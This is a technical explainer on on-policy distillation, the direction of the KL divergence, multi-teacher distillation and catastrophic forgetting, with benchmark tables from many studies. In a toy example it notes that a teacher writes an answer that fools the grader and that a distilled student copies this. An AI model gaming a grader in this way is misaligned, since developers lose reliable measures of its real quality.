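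When token probabilities are available, the direction of the KL no longer determines which model has to generate the text. *Micius-Flash* (2026), for example, computes the forward KL on text the student generated. It uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, plus one term for all other tokens combined.

### Covering both peaks or settling on one

If the student can match the teacher exactly, the two directions have the same best policy. They differ when the student can't, for example because it is much smaller. Suppose a teacher answers a question with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each 49.5% of the time, and mixes the two names up in the remaining 1%. The student is so limited that its choice of second word cannot depend on the first. Here are two students of this kind:

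| Student | "New York" | "Los Angeles" | "New Angeles" or "Los York" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Settles on one | 98% | 0.01% | 2% | 3.87 | 0.68 |

The first student has the lowest forward KL possible with this limitation. The forward KL averages over the teacher's answers, so the student must give both cities a reasonable probability, even though half of its answers are then places that don't exist. The second student's reverse KL is very close to the lowest possible. The reverse KL averages over the student's answers, so mixed-up names add a lot to it, while leaving out Los Angeles adds only about ln 2.

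Statisticians call the peaks of a distribution its *modes*, so the forward KL is called *mode-covering* and the reverse KL *mode-seeking*. Any real language model can learn that "York" follows "New", but a small student may be unable to reproduce two long lines of reasoning equally well. The direction of the KL then affects whether it learns one of them properly or a poor blend of both.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

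In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher's token probabilities supply the training signal. GKD, by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2023), trained students on their own text with feedback from the teacher at every token, and compared several loss functions. MiniLLM, by Yuxian Gu and colleagues (2023), used the reverse KL to distill large language models.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes a simple version with four steps:

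1. The student writes completions, and the software records the log-probability of each token.
2. The teacher processes each finished completion in a single forward pass, which gives the log-probability it would have assigned to each token.
3. The code gives each token the advantage ln π_T(y_t) − ln π(y_t), with both probabilities conditioned on the text so far.
4. The optimiser updates the student with the usual RL loss, including the importance ratio.

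If the student gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the advantage is −3.0 and the token becomes less likely. If the student gives it 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.80, the advantage is +0.69.

This is the penalised objective from earlier sections, E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with the task reward r set to zero and the teacher in place of π_ref. The negative of the k1 estimate of the KL goes into the reward and serves as the advantage. Thinking Machines notes that in RL code that already has a KL penalty, swapping the reference model for the teacher can take a one-line change.

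One of its examples is a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a 4-billion-parameter student treated as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The large penalties fell on tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning, but the wrong final answer got no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

There is a second way to read the same objective. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) adds and subtracts ln π_ref, where π_ref can now be the starting model again:

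KL(π‖π_T) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_{y∼π}[ ln π_T(y) − ln π_ref(y) ]

Matching the teacher is therefore the same as RL with the reward ln(π_T/π_ref) and a KL penalty to the starting model with β = 1. Suppose the teacher is the best policy for β = 1 in the three-answer example, with probabilities 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211, and the student starts from the reference. Then ln(π_T/π_ref) equals the measured reward minus a constant. If we treat each answer as one token, the first distillation update moves the logits by −0.245, 0.163 and 0.083, the same amounts as the original reward would.

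The student also learns the teacher's faults. This teacher writes C, the answer that fools the grader, 21% of the time, and a student that matches it exactly will do the same. Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low KL always corresponds to behaviour that is likely under the teacher, but that behaviour can include answers that fool the grader.

Multiplying the implicit reward by a factor λ above 1 makes the student extrapolate beyond the teacher, to a policy proportional to π_T^λ × π_ref^(1−λ). *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) found that this can improve results on mathematics and code. With several specialist teachers of the student's size, extrapolation produced a student that beat each of them. In the three-answer example, λ = 2 gives the same policy as halving β to 0.5, so C becomes the most common answer and the true quality turns negative. Extrapolation is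 therefore safest when the teacher's grader was hard to exploit.

### A gradient with a piece missing

Piskorz and colleagues point out that the four steps above do not, in general, follow the full gradient of the reverse KL over whole completions. The steps leave out how an early token changes the text the student generates after it, as does a token-level KL penalty in the loss.

In the three-answer example, where B and C begin with "Yes", the student gives that token a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.60. The usual update credits "Yes" with ln 2 = 0.69. The full gradient credits it with 0.61, because it also subtracts the 0.08 nats by which the student's continuations after "Yes" differ from the teacher's. Thinking Machines found that counting later tokens did not help in practice, although it did help in Tang and Munos's distillation runs.

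As with an ordinary KL penalty, the code can compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, for the student's top k tokens, or for only the sampled token. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) lists all three versions. Using only the sampled token is the noisiest.

Single-token feedback may also be too weak for reasoning. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) distilled a teacher into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on one GPU. When the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities, the student's accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems fell to 4.0%. When the student instead trained on the teacher's short continuations of the student's own text, accuracy reached 46.6%. The teacher itself scored only 42.0% because heavy SFT had damaged it. The base model scored 44.8%, so most of the student's lead over the teacher came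 from that damage.

### Costs and scores

Thinking Machines' main experiment started from Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT on 400,000 prompts, at which point the model solved 60% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps, using roughly 77,000 prompts and four samples per prompt. By extrapolation, continuing SFT to the same score would have taken about 2 million prompts.

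On-policy distillation used about a ninth of the computation that the longer SFT run would need if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth if the developer had to generate them. The exact saving is uncertain because nobody did the longer run. The figures also assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the actual teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model that performed slightly better.

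The experiment was inspired by results from the Qwen team, which compared distillation with RL from similar starting points:

| Qwen's training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation instead | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines' explanation is that RL gives a fixed amount of information per completion, regardless of its length, while distillation gives some for every token. To test this, the lab trained a base model with RL and then distilled the result back into the same base model. Distillation recovered the teacher's mathematics score in under 10 gradient steps, compared with 70 for RL. Because it also used shorter completions and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation overall. Even when trained on a single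 prompt, for 20 steps of 256 completions each, the distilled model came close to the teacher's score.

These savings do not include the training of the teacher. RL has to discover a good strategy, whereas distillation copies one that another model already has. The student must also give the teacher's preferred tokens some probability from the start, which is why the lab applied SFT before the main experiment. A student already close to its teacher has little to gain. LMSYS (2026) saw little change when it tried to distil mathematical ability into a strong student. It switched to a teacher that scored slightly higher with much shorter answers, averaging 6,248 tokens against the student's 18,675, so that any transfer would be easy to see.

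### Separating the writer from the direction

Comparisons of SFT with RL, or of SFT with on-policy distillation, usually change several things at once. Piskorz and colleagues varied three of them separately: the source of the training text, the direction of the KL, and the learning rate. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 students to match 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teachers on medical questions, science questions, and Countdown puzzles with three numbers. They always computed the KL over the whole vocabulary, trained for 150 steps, and ran each configuration with three random seeds.

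Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made almost no difference to the best result, with average accuracy over the three tasks reaching 72% on the student's text and 73% on the teacher's. The direction of the KL mattered more. Accuracy with the forward KL stayed between 71% and 73% for either writer and either learning rate, while with the reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%.

The medical questions show how the choices interact:

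| Writer | Direction | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Forward | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Teacher | Forward | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Student | Reverse | 69.3% | 59.3% |
| Teacher | Reverse | 5.7% | 46.0% |

With the forward KL, accuracy on this task fell by up to 11 points at the higher learning rate. But only the reverse KL on the teacher's text failed outright, and that result varied a lot between seeds.

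The gradients help to explain why. With the forward KL, the update to a token's logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is never larger than 1. With the reverse KL, it is

π(v) × ( KL(π‖π_T) − ln(π(v)/π_T(v)) )

The leading factor π(v) makes the reverse KL's gradient tiny for tokens the student rarely writes. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one of them probability 0.5 while the student gives it 0.001. The forward KL raises that token's logit by 0.499, and the reverse KL raises it by only 0.007. The student needs to learn such tokens in many of the contexts in the teacher's text. The reverse KL can also produce very large updates. If, again with two tokens, the student gives one probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the forward KL lowers its logit by 0.5 and the reverse KL lowers it by 3.5.

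Piskorz and colleagues proved that a small change in the distribution the text is sampled from causes only a small change in the expected forward-KL update, provided the network's logits are not too sensitive to its weights. No such guarantee exists for the reverse KL. They then generated training text from blends of the student and teacher, including blends that exaggerated the tendencies of one or the other. On Countdown, accuracy with the forward KL stayed above 80% for every blend. With the reverse KL and the lower learning rate, accuracy was good for blends weighted towards the student and poor for those weighted towards the teacher.

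On-policy text did help on harder problems. When the researchers tested the Countdown students on four-number puzzles without further training, those that had learned from their own text scored 10% to 15% higher than those that had learned from the teacher's, whichever direction of KL they had used. This lead did not reliably last through RL. After 300 steps of RL on four-number puzzles, the best models were ones that had learned from the teacher's text, even though some of them had scored near zero beforehand.

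The direction of the KL also affected variety. Among students with similar single-attempt scores on the original three-number puzzles, those trained with the forward KL were more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts, as its mode-covering behaviour would suggest.

In another test, the teacher reasoned in Spanish. Students trained with the reverse KL on their own text mostly kept answering in English, while those trained with any other combination of KL direction and training text switched almost entirely to Spanish. This is probably because the teacher still gives English continuations a high probability after English text, so a student that never starts writing in Spanish gets little training signal to switch. Developers who want a student to learn a teacher's skill without copying traits like its language may therefore prefer the reverse KL on the student's own text.

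The forward KL can be a misleading measure of progress when the student generates the text. Early in some runs, the students' text became almost random, and the teacher's predictions on it became nearly as random. The KL was low because the two models made similar predictions, even though the text was nonsense. Logging the teacher's entropy as well as the KL would reveal this.

The main results held when Piskorz and colleagues estimated the KL from single tokens. Removing the limit on gradient size made the reverse KL considerably worse, but gave neither writer a consistent advantage. The learning rate largely determined how much of its other abilities the student kept, which is the subject of the next section.

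The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the teachers' answers in the main experiments averaged about 94 to 135 tokens. On-policy text could matter more for long answers, where a student's early mistakes lead to contexts that the teacher's text never covers. In a test on mathematics with teacher answers averaging 622 tokens, training with the reverse KL on the student's own text gave the best result, but the test had only one run for each combination.

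### Several specialist teachers

In 2026, developers of large models began to use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models. They train separate copies of a model with RL on mathematics, coding, search and other domains, then distil them into one student. Lambert traces the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the later models trained with it.

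The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a student that writes its own answers and gets the token advantage ln(π_T/π) from the specialist for each prompt's domain. By default, the developers add a multiple of the ordinary reward advantage. They also correct for the mismatch between sampler and trainer, and discard tokens where the mismatch is large. Some of the results were:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
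|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of twelve tests. The results on web research and creative writing don't support the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. In creative writing, the best teacher was an earlier version of the student.

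DeepSeek used more than ten specialist teachers for V4 and minimised a weighted sum of the reverse KLs to them. If every teacher applied to every prompt, the best student distribution would be a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' distributions. If two equally weighted teachers gave a token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, the student would then give it about 0.007 before rescaling, so one teacher's low probability could nearly rule out a token that another favoured. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the student instead learns from the specialist relevant to the task.

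DeepSeek computes the KL over the whole vocabulary because estimates from single tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. Storing more than 100,000 scores per token for every teacher would take too much space, so the software saves the output of each teacher's last hidden layer, a much shorter list of numbers, and rebuilds the scores from it during training. It also sorts the training samples by teacher, so only one teacher's output layer has to be in GPU memory at a time.

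Other developers made different choices. *Motif 3* (2026) has six specialists and uses only the teacher's log-probability for each sampled token, with no task reward and no penalty to a reference model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists and a KL over the whole vocabulary. The method leaves out the task reward because each specialist's probabilities already reflect it after RL, which fits the implicit-reward identity above. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that a later Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.5, includes a frozen copy of the student among its teachers. On prompts where the specialists would pull the student toward unfamiliar outputs, this copy keeps it close to its original distribution, much like an ordinary reference model.

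The method does not always recover every specialist's abilities. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *No Pain, More Gain*, found that the result depends strongly on the student's starting weights, because those determine what text the teachers score. A good benchmark score at the start did not reliably predict a good result. They began with an average of the specialists' weights and, during distillation, added more of any specialist whose abilities were lagging. In a test with five domains, this recovered more of the specialists' abilities on average than starting from a plain average of the weights or from SFT.

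### Whether well-tuned SFT does as well

SFT on the specialists' text can combine them with much less compute. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, compared this SFT with multi-teacher on-policy distillation on four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The best rates for SFT were about five times those for on-policy distillation, so a shared rate would have disadvantaged one of them.

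With Qwen3-8B, SFT recovered 98.2% of the teachers' gains on a mixture of mathematics, instruction following and database tasks, and on-policy distillation recovered 97.9%. On three agent tasks, SFT recovered 99.0% and on-policy distillation 99.3%. On-policy distillation used 383 GPU-hours on the mixture and 416 on the agent tasks, compared with 26 and 18 for SFT. These totals exclude the time spent generating the teachers' text, which is done once and can be reused in later SFT runs.

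Xie and colleagues also reproduced four published comparisons, of the methods Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD. They tuned both methods in each comparison and trained SFT only on the teachers' successful answers.

| Comparison | On-policy lead as published | Lead after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 points | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 points | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 points | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 points | 0.1 |

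On-policy distillation stayed ahead in all four, but by much less. Keeping only successful answers gives SFT information from a grader as well as from the teacher. In the main experiments with Qwen3-8B, this filtering raised recovery by about 7 points for SFT and by at most 1.6 for the on-policy methods. SFT is therefore a strong alternative when a checker can select good answers, and a weaker one when no checker exists.

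The two methods differed more when the teachers were larger than the student. With 8-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, SFT recovered 99.3% of the gains on the agent tasks, while on-policy distillation recovered only 73.3%. But on tests outside those tasks, SFT lowered the student's average score by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation.

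## How much of the original model survives on-policy and off-policy training

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In the last comparison of the previous section, SFT caused more forgetting than on-policy distillation. This may be because training a model on its own text keeps it near its starting point, even without a KL penalty.

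### Many solutions, at different distances

Several policies can solve the same task but differ greatly in how far they are from the starting model. In the three-answer example, if an automatic checker accepts both B and C, any mixture of the two earns full reward.

| Policy | B | C | KL from reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Half and half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
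| Same proportions as the reference | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.20 |

On-policy training reinforces answers the model already writes, so we might expect the model to end near the bottom of this table. SFT trains the model to match the demonstrations, so a teacher who always writes C moves it 3 nats away from the original. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this difference is why RL damages earlier abilities less than SFT does.

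They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For RL on the language models, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and set the KL coefficient to zero. Their SFT data came from outside the model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry ones, and the team kept only solutions with the correct final answer. To measure earlier abilities, they tested the language models on six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

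Gentle training forgets less but also learns less, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. RL improved the new task with almost no loss on other tasks. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses, which were largest for mathematics. On chemistry, SFT's trade-off was no better with models of 7 or 14 billion parameters.

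RL differs from SFT both in training on the model's own text and in pushing down wrong answers. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Training text | With wrong answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | GRPO | REINFORCE with advantages of 1 and 0 |
| From outside | SimPO, a preference method | SFT |

REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. For the same accuracy, the on-policy methods also moved the model much less in KL divergence. Training on the model's own text therefore mattered more than training on wrong answers, at least on this task.

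### Forward KL as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of training method. Hundreds of runs with language models would have taken too much compute, so they used a small network that had learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. The new task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so for an image of a 6, any of the five even digits was correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothes.

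Runs with RL and with two different sets of SFT labels fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against the forward KL on the new task. A quadratic in the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%. The reverse KL explained 93%, so the experiment is weak evidence for preferring one direction to the other. In the language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

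If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, SFT should forget little when its labels are chosen to minimise that distance. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the toy task by drawing each label from the starting network's own distribution, restricted to digits of the correct parity. SFT on this "oracle" data gave a better trade-off between learning the task and forgetting than RL did, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. In the toy task, at least, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, not on the training algorithm. They could not build the oracle for language models because there are far too many correct answers to list.

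They also examined a rival explanation, that RL changes only a small share of the weights. They traced these sparse updates to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away very small changes. When they trained with 32-bit numbers, RL performed identically, but its updates were no longer sparse.

### When policy gradient finds the nearest solution

*RL's Razor* includes a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. It describes policy-gradient training as a repeated pair of steps:

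1. Take the current policy's answers and discard the wrong ones. The remaining distribution is the closest always-correct distribution to the current policy in reverse KL.
2. Fit the policy to that distribution as closely as the network allows.

Repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the starting model. The theorem assumes that the set of answers is finite and that each fit is exact or the fitting errors have a finite sum. It also assumes that the policies form an exponential family that includes an always-correct policy. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family.

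The assumption about fitting is also a problem, because an ordinary gradient step completes only a small part of step 2. In the example with B and C both accepted, the expected gradient is 0.175 on B's logit and 0.035 on C's, so B's lead over C grows. If we follow the exact gradient in tiny steps until the policy is right 99% of the time, B is about 60 times as likely as C, compared with 5 times under the reference. With more training, C's probability approaches zero. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for its model, and shows that even a vanishingly small KL penalty prevents this collapse there.

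Plain policy gradient tends to find solutions that were already likely under the original model, though not generally the solution nearest the reference model. In this example it ends 1.39 nats from the reference, close to the minimum of 1.20 and well below the 3.00 for a teacher who always writes C.

### A second study, and a weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy text with different models and tasks. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) or Countdown arithmetic puzzles. They then tested each model on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the SFT answers. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points:

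| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

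These runs used GRPO with a KL penalty, but dropping the penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on instruction following. Plain REINFORCE learned less than GRPO and also forgot little.

One result from Chen and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the oracle experiment. They also ran SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, sampling five answers per prompt. Those answers come from the starting distribution restricted to correct text, which is what the oracle used, yet the models forgot severely. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen lost 14.0 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge, compared with 0.5 under GRPO. With only a few fixed samples, each seen twice, the models probably learned those particular texts rather than the distribution behind them. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of every epoch, the models forgot little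 or nothing and still matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task.

Chen and colleagues also tested the forward KL as a predictor of forgetting. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, an R² of only 0.27. This figure isn't directly comparable to Shenfeld's 0.71, because it comes from a linear fit and pools tasks with very different KLs. On Countdown, the smallest Llama reached a KL of 70.6 under GRPO with no loss on other tasks. The Qwen model that lost 14.0 points had a KL of only 3.0.

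Chen and colleagues report the KLs for their two smaller models. These KLs reliably separated RL from SFT but did not predict which of the two kinds of SFT would forget more. For each model on each task, GRPO had the smallest KL and forgot the least. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of six cases.

### Less forgetting with a larger KL

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued from the SFT model with RL and no KL penalty. The RL model kept more of the original model's abilities than the SFT model did, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger.

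They looked for an explanation in the model's *circuits*, the sets of attention heads that are enough to produce its answers. In the runs that learned the new task best, the model still used 59.0% of its original circuit after SFT and 72.5% after RL. But the original circuit contained 297 heads, about half of the model's total, so even a random selection of heads would overlap with it considerably. In the main comparison of circuits, the overlaps were 52% for SFT and 68% for RL, compared with about 46% and 51% expected for random circuits of the same sizes.

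The study is a limited challenge to *RL's Razor*. Its RL model had already been through SFT, so the study compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. It measured KL on the tests of earlier abilities, whereas Shenfeld's team measured it on the new task, and it doesn't report the KL values. The circuits were identified using chemistry questions, so they don't directly show what happened to the circuits behind other abilities.

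### Forgetting under RL

RL can also forget a good deal. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the models began with low scores, because a model may retain a task easily if it met similar material in pre-training. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, average accuracy was:

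| Method | On each task just after training on it | On all five tasks at the end | On 11 outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | Not reported |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO, the paper's own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 59.5% on the outside benchmarks. SFT still caused the most forgetting, with a drop of 22.5 points on the five tasks, compared with 10.9 for GRPO and 14.1 for GSPO. The KL penalty reduced the drop for this model, though Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit to final accuracy across three model sizes.

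They blame the fact that the penalty covers only the current task's prompts, the same weakness that probably limited it in InstructGPT. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

B √(HD/2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length and D is the average KL per token, measured on the old task's prompts and the old policy's text. This bound is loose for long answers. With H = 500 and D = 0.001 nats, it allows accuracy to change by 50 points.

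CPO works without old data by penalising later changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting an equally large random set of weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered.

Results vary when models learn a sequence of tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models forgot little when they learned one task after another with RL, but forgot a great deal with SFT. Task similarity may explain some of the variation, since the robot tasks may have resembled each other more than medical questions resemble navigation.

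Cheng and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics. Outside mathematics, each improved on some tests and got worse on others, and on many tests one model improved while the other got worse. SFT on solutions by a larger Qwen model lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics and Qwen's on many of them.

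### What the theories identify as the cause

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, trace the difference to the direction of the KL. They describe a model that shows an old behaviour with probability β and a new one otherwise. When the two behaviours never overlap, SFT on new data alone has a loss of

ln( 1/(1 − β) ) + a term for how well the model imitates the new behaviour

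The first term is smallest when β, the probability that the trained model keeps the old behaviour, is 0. Training therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model had learned it perfectly. The version of RL considered here minimises the reverse KL to a target that keeps the old behaviour with probability α, so its best policy also keeps it with probability α (β = α).

However, the two objectives also have different targets, and only RL's includes the old behaviour. By the paper's formulas, the forward KL to the mixed target is also lowest at β = α, so the old behaviour is protected by being in the target. In KL-penalised RL, the reference model puts it there. In SFT, a developer can do so with *replay*, mixing old examples into the training data. If 10% of the SFT data shows the old behaviour, the trained model still shows it with probability 0.1. In RL, replay doesn't change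 the target and only guards against batches that happen to contain no old examples. The paper's mathematical model has no prompts, whereas a real language model can often tell from the prompt which behaviour is appropriate.

The direction of the KL did matter in an earlier simulation by Chen and colleagues, because the policy could only take certain shapes. A policy with one peak lost slightly more of the old behaviour under reverse KL than under forward KL. When the policy had separate peaks for old and new behaviour, reverse KL moved the new peak and left the old one almost unchanged, while forward KL took probability from the old peak. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

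In Cheng and colleagues' theory, a model first picks a strategy for solving a problem, such as exhaustive search or algebraic reduction, and then carries it out. RL strengthens all the strategies that work on the training problems, and those preferences carry over to prompts with similar internal features. If another task needs a strategy that has become less likely, performance on that task falls, even if the policy keeps the strengthened strategies in the same proportions as the reference model. SFT strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, so it can fail in more ways. Qwen's answers after RL fit part of this theory. Over equal numbers of samples, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

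Two theories from October 2026 explain how correct demonstrations can cause forgetting. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, consider a teacher who always gives the right answer but prefers one wording, such as "4" over "four". Under SFT, the model learns this preference, and because the same weights also choose the answer, it can start to get questions wrong that it previously answered correctly. RL rewards both wordings equally, so a policy that starts with no preference between them never acquires one. The proof covers a linear classifier that starts with perfect accuracy.

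Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, treat reasoning as a path through a graph. SFT on a full correct path changes the model's choices at every step, including routine steps that other tasks also use. In on-policy self-distillation, the model acts as its own teacher after seeing a hint, and the updates affect only the steps the hint mentions. This assumes that the hints mark only the essential steps.

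### Which disagreements remain

Piskorz and colleagues found that forgetting depended on the learning rate. Whoever wrote the training text, scores changed by at most 1.3 points at the low rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the high one. Their experiments made a different comparison from the ones above, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The same teacher set the target in every run, so the source of the text did not change what the model was trained towards. In a comparison of RL with SFT, the source of the text does change the target. If forgetting depends on the distribution a model ends up with, as Shenfeld's toy experiments suggest, we should expect both results.

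Differences in learning rate may still inflate the gap between SFT and RL in some studies. Cheng and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges for both, which makes their comparison fairer. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in SFT but also led to lower accuracy on the new task. In a small study, Nie found that mild SFT raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 44.8% to 51.2% with essentially no loss on two other benchmarks. After five epochs at a high learning rate, the model lost about 17% of its scores on those two benchmarks.

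Studies disagree about how well KL predicts forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that were learning new facts. Higher KL was associated with more forgetting on one dataset. The relationship often reversed on the other, but each correlation was based on only six runs. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link in models trained with a gradient-free search method, but none in models trained with GRPO. The GRPO runs had a KL penalty, which may have left too little variation in KL to reveal a link.

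### What to test before and after training

A developer should record the starting model's scores before training as a baseline. The tests should cover abilities close to the new task and distant ones, such as general knowledge, instruction following, programming and ordinary conversation, because distant abilities can fail completely. After SFT on Countdown puzzles, Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama won 0.0% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, down from 41.6%. After RL on the same puzzles instead of SFT, it won 42.0%.

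Safety behaviours need their own tests even when the new task is unrelated to safety, because an average over all benchmarks can hide a loss in them. These behaviours include refusing harmful requests, resisting prompts designed to get round refusals, and still answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on other tasks and found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL from the earlier model grew, though both fell less in larger models.

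Small losses are hard to detect with a small test. With 500 questions and accuracy near 60%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3 points. Using the same questions before and after training usually reduces this error. Reading some of the failures also helps, because a model that has only picked up the new task's answer format can appear to have lost an ability. If a clearer prompt or a few examples restore the score, the model still has the ability.

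The forward KL on the new task is easy to add, though RL logs usually show the reverse KL. The developer saves a few hundred answers by the starting model, scores them with both models at each checkpoint, and averages ln(π_ref/π). This needs no data from earlier tasks and no new text at each checkpoint. A sharp rise in the forward KL compared with other runs on the same task is a good reason to run the full tests early.

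The same calculation on a few hundred varied prompts from outside the task comes closer to what Luo and colleagues' bound requires. Neither number has a safe threshold that carries over between tasks, so a low value doesn't justify skipping the tests. Chen and colleagues, for example, reported a loss of 14.0 points at a KL of 3.0.
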